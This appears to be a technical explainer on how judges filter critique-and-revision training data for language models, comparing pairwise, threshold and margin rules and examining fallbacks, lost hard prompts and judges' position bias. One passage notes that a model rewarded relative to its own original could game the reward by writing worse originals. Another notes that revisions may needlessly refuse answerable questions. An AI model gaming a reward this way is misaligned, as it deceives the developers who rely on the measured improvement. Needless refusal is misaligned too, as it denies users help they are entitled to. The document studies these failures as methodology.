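# Keeping a Revision Because It Beats the Original or Because It Clears a Score Threshold

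## What are the two rules for keeping a revision?

Critique and revision is a way of making training data for language models. A model answers a prompt, criticises its answer (the *original*) against a written principle, and uses the criticism to rewrite it. Developers then train a model on the rewritten answer (the *revision*). Some revisions are worse than the originals, so a pipeline may include a *judge*, a language model or other program that decides whether each revision enters the training set.

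The judge can decide whether to keep a revision in two ways. Under the *pairwise rule*, it reads both answers, and the revision stays only if the judge prefers it to the original. Under the *threshold rule*, it scores the revision alone, which stays only if the score reaches a fixed mark. The rules can disagree because a poor revision may still beat a worse original, and a good revision may lose to a better one.

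### From a prompt to a training example

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice can sit on the counter before it must be thrown out. The original answer is: "Rice keeps on the counter for most of the day. If it smells fine, it is fine to eat." The developer's principle is that an answer should not expose the reader to avoidable risk and should still answer the question. Given this principle, the model critiques the answer for setting a dangerously long limit and for relying on smell, which cannot reveal the toxin that bacteria may leave in rice. The model then writes a revision: "Refrigerate cooked rice within two hours, and throw it out if it has sat for longer. You can't tell by smell whether it is safe, and reheating does not destroy the toxin that bacteria can leave behind." If the judge accepts the revision, the prompt and revision become one training example.

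The instructions for critique and revision can be brief. In the templates of *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critique consists of a rationale and a short list of required changes. The reviser must use only that critique and must not mention the first answer, because the trained model will see the prompt without that answer. A revision that opened by apologising for an earlier mistake would teach the model to apologise for mistakes it hadn't made.

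Supervised fine-tuning, the usual final step, adjusts the model's parameters to make a target answer y more probable given a prompt x, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It minimises −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y after x. This loss doesn't measure the quality of y, so if y contains an error, fine-tuning makes the error more probable too.

### Constitutional AI trained on revisions without filtering them

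The historical starting point is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. In its critique, it wrote that this was an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and it then revised its answer to advise against the plan. The model critiqued and revised its answer to each prompt four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.

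Bai and colleagues say in their introduction that they fine-tuned on the final revised responses, but in their methods section they specify revisions "from all revisional steps". The second description fits the rest of the paper better, because they also trained a series of models on revisions up to and including the first, second, third and fourth. If it is right, 182,831 prompts supplied about 731,000 revisions. To preserve helpfulness, they also included two ordinary answers to each of another 135,296 prompts.

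They describe no filter in which a judge compares a revision with its original, or scores it, before training. One of their printed examples, about stealing from a grocery store, shows what an unfiltered chain can contain. In the second critique, the model calls the first revision perfect, then rewrites it anyway, almost word for word. In the fourth critique, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though the prompt mentions no child, and the fourth revision leaves out that theft is against the law.

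Still, the revisions helped on average. Harmlessness scores rose with each round, although helpfulness scores fell, and the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. The prompts were meant to draw out bad originals, so there was a lot of room for improvement and probably less need for a filter. The second stage of Constitutional AI did include both tools a filter needs, a model that chose the better of two answers and a preference model that scored single answers. Bai and colleagues used both for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, and did not use them to select revisions.

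### Why later pipelines filter

Revision is riskier when the original is already good. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often answers violated a set of principles before and after one cycle of a method adapted from Self-Refine, in which a model revises in response to its own feedback. On twelve unusual principles that the model had not learned to follow, revision cut violations from 7.717% to 1.838%. On helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which the model already respected, it raised violations from 0.267% to 0.600%. With 500 prompts and three principles, that would be an increase from only four violations to nine.

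Other papers have also found that revisions can be worse than the originals. In *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a model specifically to revise answers and found that it generally improved weak answers but occasionally made strong ones worse. In *FINEST* (2026), which concerns answers on sensitive topics, the originals outperformed the revisions in one of the comparisons.

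A revision can damage a response by introducing a mistake, or by refusing a question that deserved an answer in order to remove a risk. It can also just make the response longer. In *Refine-n-Judge*, Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a one-sentence description of summer gets wordier as the model keeps refining it without a judge. But a longer response is not necessarily padded. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to critique and revise within a single response. These models' final answers averaged 568 tokens, compared with 284 when the untrained models followed explicit revision prompts. Some of the extra text was useful, since the share of refusals that offered neither an explanation nor an alternative fell from 14.3% to 7.5%.

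The effect of filtering on a trained model is clearest where a program can check the answers. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The model solved 41.0% of puzzles at the first try before training, 52.9% after training on 6,500 unfiltered revisions, and 63.0% after training on 5,900 revisions that passed a correctness check. Training on its own correct first attempts gave 55.2%. He and colleagues conclude that noisy revisions actively hurt. The unfiltered revisions did give worse results than either set of filtered data, but they were still better than no training.

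### The rules in notation

Here x is the prompt, y0 is the original answer, and y1 is the revision. A comparison J(x, y0, y1) returns 1 if the judge prefers the revision, −1 if it prefers the original, and 0 for a tie. A score S(x, y) is a number that rates a single answer y. The developer sets the threshold τ and the margin m in advance, with m above zero.

| Rule | Keep y1 when | What the judge reads |
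|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | J(x, y0, y1) = 1 | The prompt and both answers together |
| Threshold | S(x, y1) ≥ τ | The prompt and the revision |
| Margin | S(x, y1) − S(x, y0) ≥ m | The prompt and each answer, in separate readings |

The *margin rule* uses scores, as the threshold rule does, but it is relative because it compares the revision's score with the original's. On a five-point scale, a revision that raises the score from 1 to 2 satisfies a margin of 1 but is still a bad answer. If a judge is lenient on a particular prompt and adds a constant b to every score, the margin rule is unaffected, since (S(x, y1) + b) − (S(x, y0) + b) = S(x, y1) − S(x, y0). Under the threshold rule, the same leniency can make a revision pass when it otherwise wouldn't.

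Chen and colleagues use a method close to the margin rule. They subtract the original's score from the revision's and compare the difference with two cut-offs, 0.3 and 1.0, to label examples as needing a major revision, a minor one or none. They train the reviser on those labels, but don't use the difference to filter the final training set. *Reflect* differs from the threshold rule because it applies its threshold to the original, to decide whether to revise it. The model scores its original from 1 to 5 on each principle and revises it if any score is below 3, but no second score determines whether to keep the revision.

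A pairwise verdict can also serve as a reward. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell and colleagues reward the model during reinforcement learning when a judge prefers its revision to its own original. Because this standard is relative, a model could earn the reward by writing worse originals, so they also compare the new model's original with the untrained model's answer.

For the rice question, a comparison prompt might read:

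> Below are a question and two answers. Decide which answer better follows this principle: answer the question without exposing the reader to avoidable risk. Ignore the answers' length and order. The question is "How long can cooked rice sit out before I have to throw it away?" Answer A is "Rice keeps on the counter for most of the day. If it smells fine, it is fine to eat." Answer B is "Refrigerate cooked rice within two hours, and throw it out if it has sat out longer. You can't judge its safety by smell, and reheating does not destroy the toxin that bacteria can leave behind." Explain your choice in one sentence, then write A, B or TIE.

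A scoring prompt for the same revision contains no trace of the original:

> Rate how well the answer below follows this principle: do not expose the reader to avoidable risk, and do answer the question. A 1 means the answer plainly violates the principle, a 3 means it follows the principle with a notable gap, and a 5 means it follows the principle fully. The question is "How long can cooked rice sit out before I have to throw it away?" The answer is "Refrigerate cooked rice within two hours, and throw it out if it has sat for longer. Smell is no guide, and reheating does not destroy the toxin that bacteria can leave behind." Explain your rating in one sentence, then write the number.

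Neither prompt includes the critique or identifies the revision as a revision. For the margin rule, the pipeline runs the scoring prompt once with each answer.

### What kinds of judge are there?

A prompted language model is the most flexible judge because changing the prompt changes what it returns. The comparison template in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls for brief reasoning and then the letter of the better answer. Bai and colleagues instead use the probabilities their model assigned to the two options, which gives a degree of preference. A judge can also return several scores, which the developer then has to combine. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has a judge rate reflections on documents for relevance, specificity, tone and grounding in a constitution, each from 1 to 5. A reflection passes if its mean score is at least 4 and no individual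 score is 2 or lower. These reflections are not revisions, but the same test would be a threshold rule if applied to revisions.

A *reward model* is trained on preferences and gives each answer a single numerical score. The threshold and margin rules can use this score directly, and the model can also act as a pairwise judge if the pipeline picks the answer with the higher score. A reward model trained on comparisons learns mainly about differences between answers to the same prompt, so a score of 2.3 has no obvious meaning until someone has checked what answers with that score look like.

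The third kind of judge is a *verifier*, which returns pass or fail. It may run code against tests or check a final answer against a known solution. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, write it as a function v that equals 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. They leave correct originals alone, have the model revise incorrect ones with an expert answer as a reference, and keep a revision only if v = 1. This is a threshold rule with τ = 1, but keeping only revisions that score higher than the original would give the same result, because every original sent for revision scored 0. Most questions about tone, safety or helpfulness have no verifier, so the choice between the rules matters more there.

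### What happens after a rejection?

Each rule determines which revisions to accept, but not what to do with a prompt whose revision is rejected. That choice is the *fallback*. A pipeline can train on the original, drop the prompt, or revise again.

Training on the original when a revision is rejected keeps every prompt in the training set. This suits the pairwise rule, since the judge did not prefer the revision, and Cayir and colleagues retain the last accepted answer in this way. Under the threshold rule, it can mean training on the worse answer. If the original would score 1, the revision scores 3 and τ is 4, the pipeline rejects the revision and trains on the original. A developer can prevent this by applying the threshold to originals too, but then needs another fallback for prompts where both answers fail.

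Dropping a prompt when both the original and the revision fail keeps known bad targets out of training, but it changes the mix of questions. Zhang and colleagues do this. If z is the share of originals that pass and r is the share of failed originals that the model repairs, the share of prompts that yield a training example is z + (1 − z)r. For example, if 5% of originals pass and the model repairs 60% of the rest, 62% of prompts survive. The model failed twice on the other 38%, so the training set favours prompts that the model can already answer or whose answers it can fix. Developers face a similar choice before any revision exists. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes two versions of a safety dataset, one that excludes every response that a classifier flags as unsafe and one that replaces each flagged response with a rewritten one.

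Revising again uses more computation on the difficult prompts. In *R2-Write* (2026), a judge scores each version of a piece of writing and gives feedback for the next, until the score passes a threshold or the number of rounds reaches a limit. Any pipeline with a limit still needs a rule for handling answers that never pass.

We can't compare the rules until we fix the fallback, which is what the pipeline does after rejecting a revision. Given 1,000 prompts, the pairwise rule might accept 700 revisions and the threshold rule 400. If the pipeline drops rejected prompts, one model trains on 700 examples and the other on 400, so a difference between them may come from the amount of data or the mix of questions. If it trains on the original answers instead, both models see 1,000 examples, but 300 are unrevised under the pairwise rule and 600 under the threshold rule. If it revises again, the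 threshold rule gets more attempts because it rejects more revisions, and some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

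## What would each rule put into the training set if the judge were always right?

The two rules would keep different revisions even if the judge never made a mistake. Suppose every answer has a true quality, expressed as a number on a single scale that applies to all prompts. A perfect pairwise judge always prefers the answer with the higher number, and a perfect scorer always returns that number, though real judges do neither reliably.

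### The four cases

A revision can be better or worse than its original, and it can score above or below the threshold τ. The rice question can produce all four combinations.

If the original says rice can sit out for most of the day and the revision gives the correct limit of two hours, both rules keep the revision because it is better than the original and above the threshold. If the original gives the correct limit and the revision is a refusal to discuss food safety, both rules reject the revision because it is worse than the original and below the threshold.

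The rules disagree about the other two combinations. Suppose the original again allows rice to sit out for most of the day, and the revision reads: "Rice keeps on the counter for about six hours. After that, throw it out." The revision is less dangerous than the original, but six hours is three times the safe limit. The pairwise rule keeps the revision because it beats the original, while the threshold rule rejects it because a reader who followed it could still fall ill.

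Now suppose the original reads: "Refrigerate cooked rice within two hours, and throw it out if it has sat for longer. Reheating does not destroy the toxin that bacteria can leave behind." The revision cuts the second sentence. The reader still gets the right limit, but might now try to make old rice safe by reheating it. The threshold rule keeps this revision because it scores high enough, while the pairwise rule rejects it because the original was better.

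Training on the six-hour answer could still improve a model that would otherwise have written "most of the day". Training on the shortened answer, even though it is acceptable, could make a model slightly worse if that model would otherwise have given the full answer.

Some evidence suggests that targets below the bar can help a weak model. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's attempts at programming tasks. Before training, the smaller model solved 7.0% of the issues in a standard benchmark. Training on 5,000 attempts that failed their tests raised this to about 28%, while 5,000 successful attempts raised it to 30.9%. But the failed attempts were mostly sound, since another model marked only about 7% of their steps as harmful. The result is therefore weaker evidence about training on an answer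 whose main recommendation is dangerous.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how often the rules disagree and how this affects the averages. Let the quality of originals, q0, be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each revision adds a gain g, which is independent of q0 and normally distributed with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5. The revision's quality is q1 = q0 + g, which has mean 0.3, variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and standard deviation of about 1.118.

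The pairwise rule keeps every revision with a positive gain, which is a share of Φ(0.3 / 0.5) = Φ(0.6) = 0.726, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the threshold rule to keep the same share, its threshold must be 0.6 standard deviations below the average revision's score, so τ = 0.3 − 0.6 × 1.118 = −0.37. Out of 1,000 prompts, the four cases then occur as follows.

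| Revision against original | Revision against bar | Pairwise rule | Threshold rule | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Above | Keeps | Keeps | 582 |
| Better | Below | Keeps | Rejects | 144 |
| Worse | Above | Rejects | Keeps | 144 |
| Worse | Below | Rejects | Rejects | 130 |

Each rule keeps 726 revisions, a fifth of which the other rule rejects. The pairwise rule removes all 274 of the model's regressions, while the threshold rule removes 130 and keeps 144.

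If we discard everything in a normal distribution that is more than 0.6 standard deviations below the mean, the average of what remains is 0.459 standard deviations above that mean. The pairwise rule applies this cutoff to the gain, so the kept revisions gain 0.3 + 0.459 × 0.5 = 0.53 on average. Their originals average 0 because the gain is unrelated to the original's quality, so the revisions also average 0.53.

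The threshold rule filters on the revision's quality, which averages 0.3 + 0.459 × 1.118 = 0.81 after filtering. Most of this 0.51 increase comes from selecting better originals. The gain contributes a fifth of the variance in revision quality (0.25 of 1.25), so it contributes a fifth of the increase, which raises the average gain to 0.3 + 0.10 = 0.40.

| Revisions kept | Pairwise rule | Threshold rule |
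|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Average quality of their originals | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Average gain | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Share worse than the original | 0% | 20% |
| Share below the bar | 20% | 0% |

The threshold rule keeps the 726 best revisions, so it gives the highest possible average quality for that number. But about half of that average was already present in the originals. The rule tends to keep revisions for prompts that the model already answered well. The pairwise rule gives the highest possible average gain for the same number of revisions, and in this model its selections don't depend on how good the original was.

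### The fallback reverses the ranking

These averages describe the training set only if the pipeline drops the prompts whose revisions it rejects. If it trains on the originals for those prompts, all 1,000 prompts stay in the set and the pairwise rule produces the higher average.

Under the pairwise rule, 72.6% of the set is revisions that average 0.53 and 27.4% is originals that average 0, so the whole set averages 0.38. Under the threshold rule, the kept revisions average 0.81, but the originals that replace the rejected ones average −1.09, so the whole set averages 0.726 × 0.81 − 0.274 × 1.09 = 0.29.

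With this fallback, the pipeline chooses between the original and the revision for every prompt. The pairwise rule always keeps the better one, so the quality of the answer it keeps is max(q0, q1), the highest possible from those two answers. The threshold rule can keep a revision that is worse than the original because it clears the threshold, or return to a worse original because the revision falls short.

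The threshold rule does slightly worse here than no filter: training on all the revisions would give an average of 0.30. This is because the revisions it rejects average −1.06, and the originals it restores are a little worse. Changing the threshold helps only slightly. The best threshold for this fallback is −1.2, which keeps 91% of revisions and gives an average of 0.31.

The main attraction of the threshold rule is that it keeps every answer below the threshold out of the training set. It no longer does this if the pipeline goes back to the original whenever a revision scores too low. Under either rule, a prompt then ends up with an answer below the threshold exactly when both the original and the revision are below it. That happens for 24% of prompts, compared with 27% if the pipeline keeps every revision. To keep these answers out, the developer has to drop those prompts or find better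 answers to them.

The least realistic assumption in the model is that the gain does not depend on the original. In practice a weak answer has more room for improvement, as Chen and colleagues found with their reviser. Suppose instead that the expected gain is 0.3 − 0.3 × q0, with random variation of standard deviation 0.4. On average, an original at −1 then gains 0.6 and an original at 1 gains nothing. Across all prompts, the gain still has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5, so the pairwise rule still keeps 73% of revisions.

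The rules differ more when the judge is always right. The revisions that the pairwise rule keeps now average 0.25, less than the 0.30 for all revisions, because most of them are repairs to weak answers. A threshold rule that keeps the same share averages 0.67, but 29% of the revisions it keeps are regressions. If originals replace the rejected revisions, the whole set averages 0.38 under the pairwise rule and 0.20 under the threshold rule. A developer who looked only at the kept revisions would conclude that the pairwise filter had made the data worse, even though it had produced the best whole set available.

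### A fixed bar with dropping loses the hard prompts

A poor original often means that the prompt is hard for the model. In the first version of the worked example, a revision clears the threshold 91% of the time if the original has quality 0, 26% if the original is at −1, and 0.4% if it is at −2. The pairwise rule keeps 73% of revisions whatever the original's quality.

If the pipeline drops rejected prompts, the threshold rule removes nearly all the prompts that the model handles worst. In a safety dataset, these may be the prompts the developer built it for. The pairwise rule keeps most of them, but with poor targets, since the revisions it keeps for originals that score −2 average about −1.5. Revising again does little for the hardest prompts under the threshold rule, because each attempt has a 0.4% chance of passing, so a prompt would need about 250 attempts on average.

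The best measurements of this loss come from mathematics, where developers often use *rejection sampling*. A model answers each problem several times, a program discards the wrong answers, and the developers fine-tune a model on the rest. The filter is a threshold rule, although no answers are revised, and it drops problems with no correct answer.

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a dataset built this way from MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The hardest level had the most problems but supplied only 10.5% of the answers, and 51.1% of its problems had no new correct answer in the dataset. They found less of this bias on easier school problems, where most questions quickly get a correct answer.

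A newer model had the same problem. In *Aryabhata*, Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) developed a model for an Indian engineering entrance exam and sampled four solutions to each of about 130,000 questions. The model never solved 31,470 of them, or 24%. It solved 67,247 all four times, and these easy questions supplied 80% of the correct solutions. Rastogi and colleagues fine-tuned on only a tenth of that easy material and saved the unsolved questions for reinforcement learning.

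Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 answers from a small open model for each of 100 counting problems. Chaudhry classed 34 of the problems as hard because the model had solved them at most once in eight tries. Those 34 problems produced 595 of the 7,961 correct answers, or 7.5%. Five of the 100 problems produced no correct answers.

The imbalance can also grow if developers repeat the process. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) ran five rounds of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning on math questions with images. The questions were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, but in the filtered data the easiest level made up about half and the hardest almost disappeared. Over the rounds, questions that the model always got right took up a growing share of the data. Correct answers to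 the hardest questions also became 56.5% shorter.

It is less clear how much the missing prompts matter. Tong and colleagues tested this by sampling more often on hard problems, until each problem had the same number of correct answers or the harder ones had more. Compared with training on an ordinary rejection-sampled dataset of about the same size (590,000 examples), favouring the hard problems raised the average score over six benchmarks from 35.2% to 39.7% for Llama3-8B, but only from 48.3% to 49.4% for DeepSeekMath-7B, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. Ensuring that every hard problem had at least one answer barely helped. So a pipeline that produces one revision per prompt may not gain much just by keeping hard prompts in the set.

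Chaudhry's results also suggest that models learn little about hard problems from filtered data. The untrained model solved 29.0% of hard test problems, and the models fine-tuned on correct answers solved 23.3% to 29.7%. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts reached 40.7% to 58.0%. But reinforcement learning also used the wrong answers and kept sampling new answers as the model improved, so the lost prompts cannot explain the whole gap. Chaudhry suggests that capping the answers per prompt might narrow the gap, but does not test this.

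Rejection sampling probably exaggerates the imbalance that a revision pipeline would have. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time, whereas a pipeline with one revision per prompt includes each prompt once or not at all. Such a pipeline can still leave out many prompts. He et al. began one experiment with 10,000 questions, about half of which the model had answered correctly. They asked for three revisions of each answer, kept only the correct revisions, and finished with 6,000 examples. If the set included nearly all the questions with correct original answers, it can have included only about 1,000 of the 5,000 that the model had got wrong.

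Developers can reduce the loss by making more attempts at hard prompts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure that tries every problem twice, those still without a correct answer ten times, and any that remain unsolved a hundred times. This can require a lot of computing. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples to build their datasets, which took around 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor.

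Changing the mix of existing examples takes fewer resources. When Guo and colleagues repeated correct answers so that every question with at least one correct answer appeared equally often, one model's average score rose from 41.0% to 42.8%. But repetition can't restore a question that has no correct answer among the existing examples.

A third remedy is to use the sound parts of a failed example. Slinko and colleagues took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed programming attempts from a dataset in which 61% had failed, and had a model mark the harmful steps in the failed ones. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, which could read those steps but was not trained to reproduce them. It solved 32.2% of benchmark issues, compared with 30.9% when they dropped the failed attempts and 28.5% when they trained on every step of both groups. The same approach might work for a long revision with one bad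 passage, but not for a short answer that is wrong as a whole.

### When the judge can only pass or fail an answer

If the verifier returns only 1 or 0, the two rules can disagree only when the original and the revision get the same result. If only the revision passes, both rules keep it, and if only the original passes, both reject the revision.

When the original and the revision both pass or both fail, they tie, and the result depends on how the pairwise rule treats ties. As defined here, the pairwise rule keeps a revision only if it wins. If both answers pass, the threshold rule therefore keeps the revision and the pairwise rule does not. If both fail, neither rule keeps it. If the developer instead gives ties to the revision, both rules keep it when both answers pass, but only the pairwise rule keeps it when both fail, which puts a wrong answer into the training set.

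Ties are likely to be common. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied how eight models reconsidered their answers while solving math problems. More than 90% of these reconsiderations left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) also found that over 90% of revisions did not change whether the answer was correct.

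In both studies, the models reconsidered their answers while reasoning, without a separate critique or being told that anything was wrong. Telling a model it made a mistake may not help much. When He and colleagues told a model they hadn't yet trained whether its answers to competition problems were correct and asked for revisions, its accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 60.7%. After they trained it on correct revisions, the same procedure raised its accuracy from 66.7% to 71.7%.

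Suppose that 600 of 1,000 originals pass, and that revision breaks 20 of these and repairs 20 of the others. Both answers pass for 580 prompts and both fail for 380. The threshold rule keeps 600 revisions, while the pairwise rule keeps 20. The pipeline's fallback for rejected revisions can remove most of this difference. If it uses the original when the original passes and drops the prompt otherwise, the threshold rule produces 600 revisions and 20 originals, and the pairwise rule produces 20 revisions and 600 originals. Both sets contain correct answers to the same 620 prompts. If the pipeline instead uses originals without checking them, both sets also contain the same 380 wrong answers.

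The remaining choice is between two correct answers for 580 prompts, and it can affect features that the verifier does not measure. He and colleagues have the model rephrase answers that are already correct, and they keep the new version if it is correct too. The rephrased answers are usually shorter, which may teach the model to be more concise. A strict pairwise rule would reject all of them because they only tie with the originals.

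Han and colleagues take the opposite view of such revisions. In reinforcement learning, they give a score of −0.1 for repairing a wrong answer, −0.3 for trying and failing to repair one, and −0.5 for revising an answer that was already correct, whether or not the revision breaks it. They want the model to stop once it has a correct answer.

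## How much does the order of the two answers decide the verdict?

A pairwise judge reads both answers in one prompt, so one has to come first. Many judges favour an answer partly because of its position, which researchers call *position bias*. Some favour the first answer and others the second. The threshold and margin rules avoid this problem because their judge reads one answer at a time.

Revision filters are especially exposed to position bias. A revision is often a near copy of its original, with a sentence cut or a figure changed, so the judge may find little besides the order to distinguish them. A carelessly designed pipeline also uses the same order in every prompt, with the original as Answer A and the revision as Answer B. The comparison prompt for the rice question uses this order and tells the judge to ignore it, but the judge may still be influenced by it. If the order were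 random, the resulting errors would favour originals and revisions about equally, but with a fixed order they all favour the same side, so the filter keeps either too many revisions or too few.

### The same judge can keep 420 revisions or 720

Suppose a pipeline has 1,000 pairs. The revision is clearly better in 420 and clearly worse in 280, and the judge gets all of these right in either order. In the other 300, the judge can't tell which answer is better, so it picks whichever comes second.

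| How the pipeline orders the answers | Revisions kept | Kept only because of their slot |
|---|---|---|
| Revision always second | 720 | 300 |
| Revision always first | 420 | 0 |
| Random order for each pair | About 570 | About 150 |
| Both orders, revision must win twice | 420 | 0 |

The answers and the judge are the same in every row, but a developer using the win rate to measure how well the model revises would get 72% with one template and 42% with the other.

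Randomizing the order of the two answers removes the average bias, since about half of the 300 undecided pairs go each way, but it doesn't make the individual verdicts more accurate. About 150 of the 570 accepted revisions, or 26%, are in the training set only because of the random order, and the pipeline's records don't distinguish them from the revisions that won on merit.

The harm depends on whether the answers in each of the 300 pairs differ in quality. If they are equally good, it hardly matters which one the model trains on. Suppose instead that the judge has missed 100 improvements and 100 regressions, and that the other 100 revisions are no different in quality from the originals. Randomizing the order would then keep about 50 of the improvements and 50 of the regressions.

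In an *order swap*, the judge sees the same pair twice, with the answers exchanged the second time. In the undecided pairs, the revision wins only when it is second. A pipeline that requires it to win both times therefore rejects all 300 revisions, including the 100 regressions and the 100 improvements.

Real judges are rarely so predictable. Suppose the judge picks the second slot 80% of the time when it can't distinguish the revision from the original, and each call is independent. Such a revision wins in both orders with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the pipeline would keep 48 of the 300 on average. A judge with no position bias that picked at random would keep 75. Swapping the order therefore also removes many random verdicts, though it works best against a strong bias.

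### How often verdicts change

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test that resembles revision filtering because the two answers in each pair were so alike. GPT-3.5 answered each opening question from MT-Bench's 80 open-ended conversations twice, and three models judged each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%.

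Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first. Claude-v1 favoured it on 75.0% of all pairs, but on only 11.2% when the researchers renamed the two assistants, so it had partly been favouring the label "Assistant A". Adding three example judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, though Zheng and colleagues caution that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate.

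Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 models judge advice about interpersonal conflicts for *Language Model Council*. On average, the models preferred the same answer in both orders only 49.2% of the time, ranging from 23.5% to 74.6%.

More recent tests find the same problem. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, an average of 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in answers, the eight judges were inconsistent 31.4% of the time on average, and the best was inconsistent 24.4% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency rates from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

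A judge can contradict itself even when the answers stay in the same order, so a changed verdict after a swap doesn't prove position bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of the inconsistency such noise could explain. If a judge has a stable preference and picks the preferred answer with probability p on each independent call, two calls disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If a judge instead ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability q, swapping the answers between calls makes it contradict itself with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%.

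In tests of four families of open models, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The rate for Gemma was 78.8%, which is what a judge would produce if it ignored the answers and picked the first slot 88% of the time. The rate for Qwen was 42.1%, which either noise or a milder position bias could explain.

When the rate is below 50%, it helps to check which slot won. If noise were the only cause, judges should pick the first slot both times as often as they pick the second slot both times. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* picked the first slot both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in only 4.2%, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

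### The bias depends on the judge

For *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave three judges the same comparisons of news summaries in both orders. They used the least random sampling setting to minimize the effect of chance. The order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict in 142 comparisons, GPT-4o-mini's in 329 and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 908. In 794 of those 908, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, choosing the second summary both times in 68 comparisons and the first both times in 38.

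They also prove that verdicts from a single order can't reveal this bias. In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers the revision are a + b when the revision comes first and a − b when it comes second, where a depends on the answers and b on the slot. If the revision always comes second, the verdicts can only be used to estimate a − b, and collecting more of them doesn't separate a from b. With both orders, a is half the sum of the two log-odds and b is half the difference.

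For example, suppose a judge gives the revision an 80% chance of being better when it comes second and 40% when it comes first. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so their average, a, is 0.49, which corresponds to a 62% preference for the revision. A pipeline that ran only the comparison with the revision second would record a confident win.

### A rewrite that won because of its slot

Lin (2026) found this problem in a working system. *Reels-RSI* describes an AI agent that makes short explanatory videos by following a written playbook. A second agent rewrites the playbook. The system applies the pairwise rule to these instructions rather than to answers, keeping a new version only if a judge prefers the videos it produces.

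The judge voted three times on each topic. The order of the two videos alternated, always starting with the new version second, so the new version was second in two of the three votes. A judge that always picked the second video would have favored the new version two to one on every topic. The new version won 11 votes to 1 across the four topics used to develop it. It also won all four topics held back as a check, each by the same two-to-one margin.

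Lin then repeated the judging without changing the videos. The judge preferred the new version in all 48 votes when it came second but in only 14 of 24 when it came first, which could be chance. Two other judges chose the second video 67% and 62% of the time. When the original judge scored each video separately, the two versions scored almost the same.

An equal number of votes in each order would not have fixed this. If the version in the second slot always wins, each version gets the same number of votes from its position alone, and these hide the informative votes. Lin instead compares how often each version wins from the first slot, which the judge disfavours. The version with the higher rate wins the topic, and equal rates are a tie. Under this rule, the new version won five of the eight topics and tied the other three.

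### What happens with closely matched answers

The most detailed evidence on closely matched texts comes from *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, by Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026). They had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Judges often favour longer texts, so a program counted the words in each summary and sent it back for rewriting until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary won about 74% of comparisons before this step and about 57% after it.

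Four judges each compared all 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them. When a judge had to name a winner, swapping the summaries changed the winner in between 24% and 53% of pairs.

Judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, though in one of those by only a percentage point. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first both times in 52% of pairs and whichever came second in 1%. With the article last, it chose the second both times in 26% and the first in 7%. Moving the source text can therefore reverse a judge's bias, so a developer who measures the bias with one template can't assume it is the same with another.

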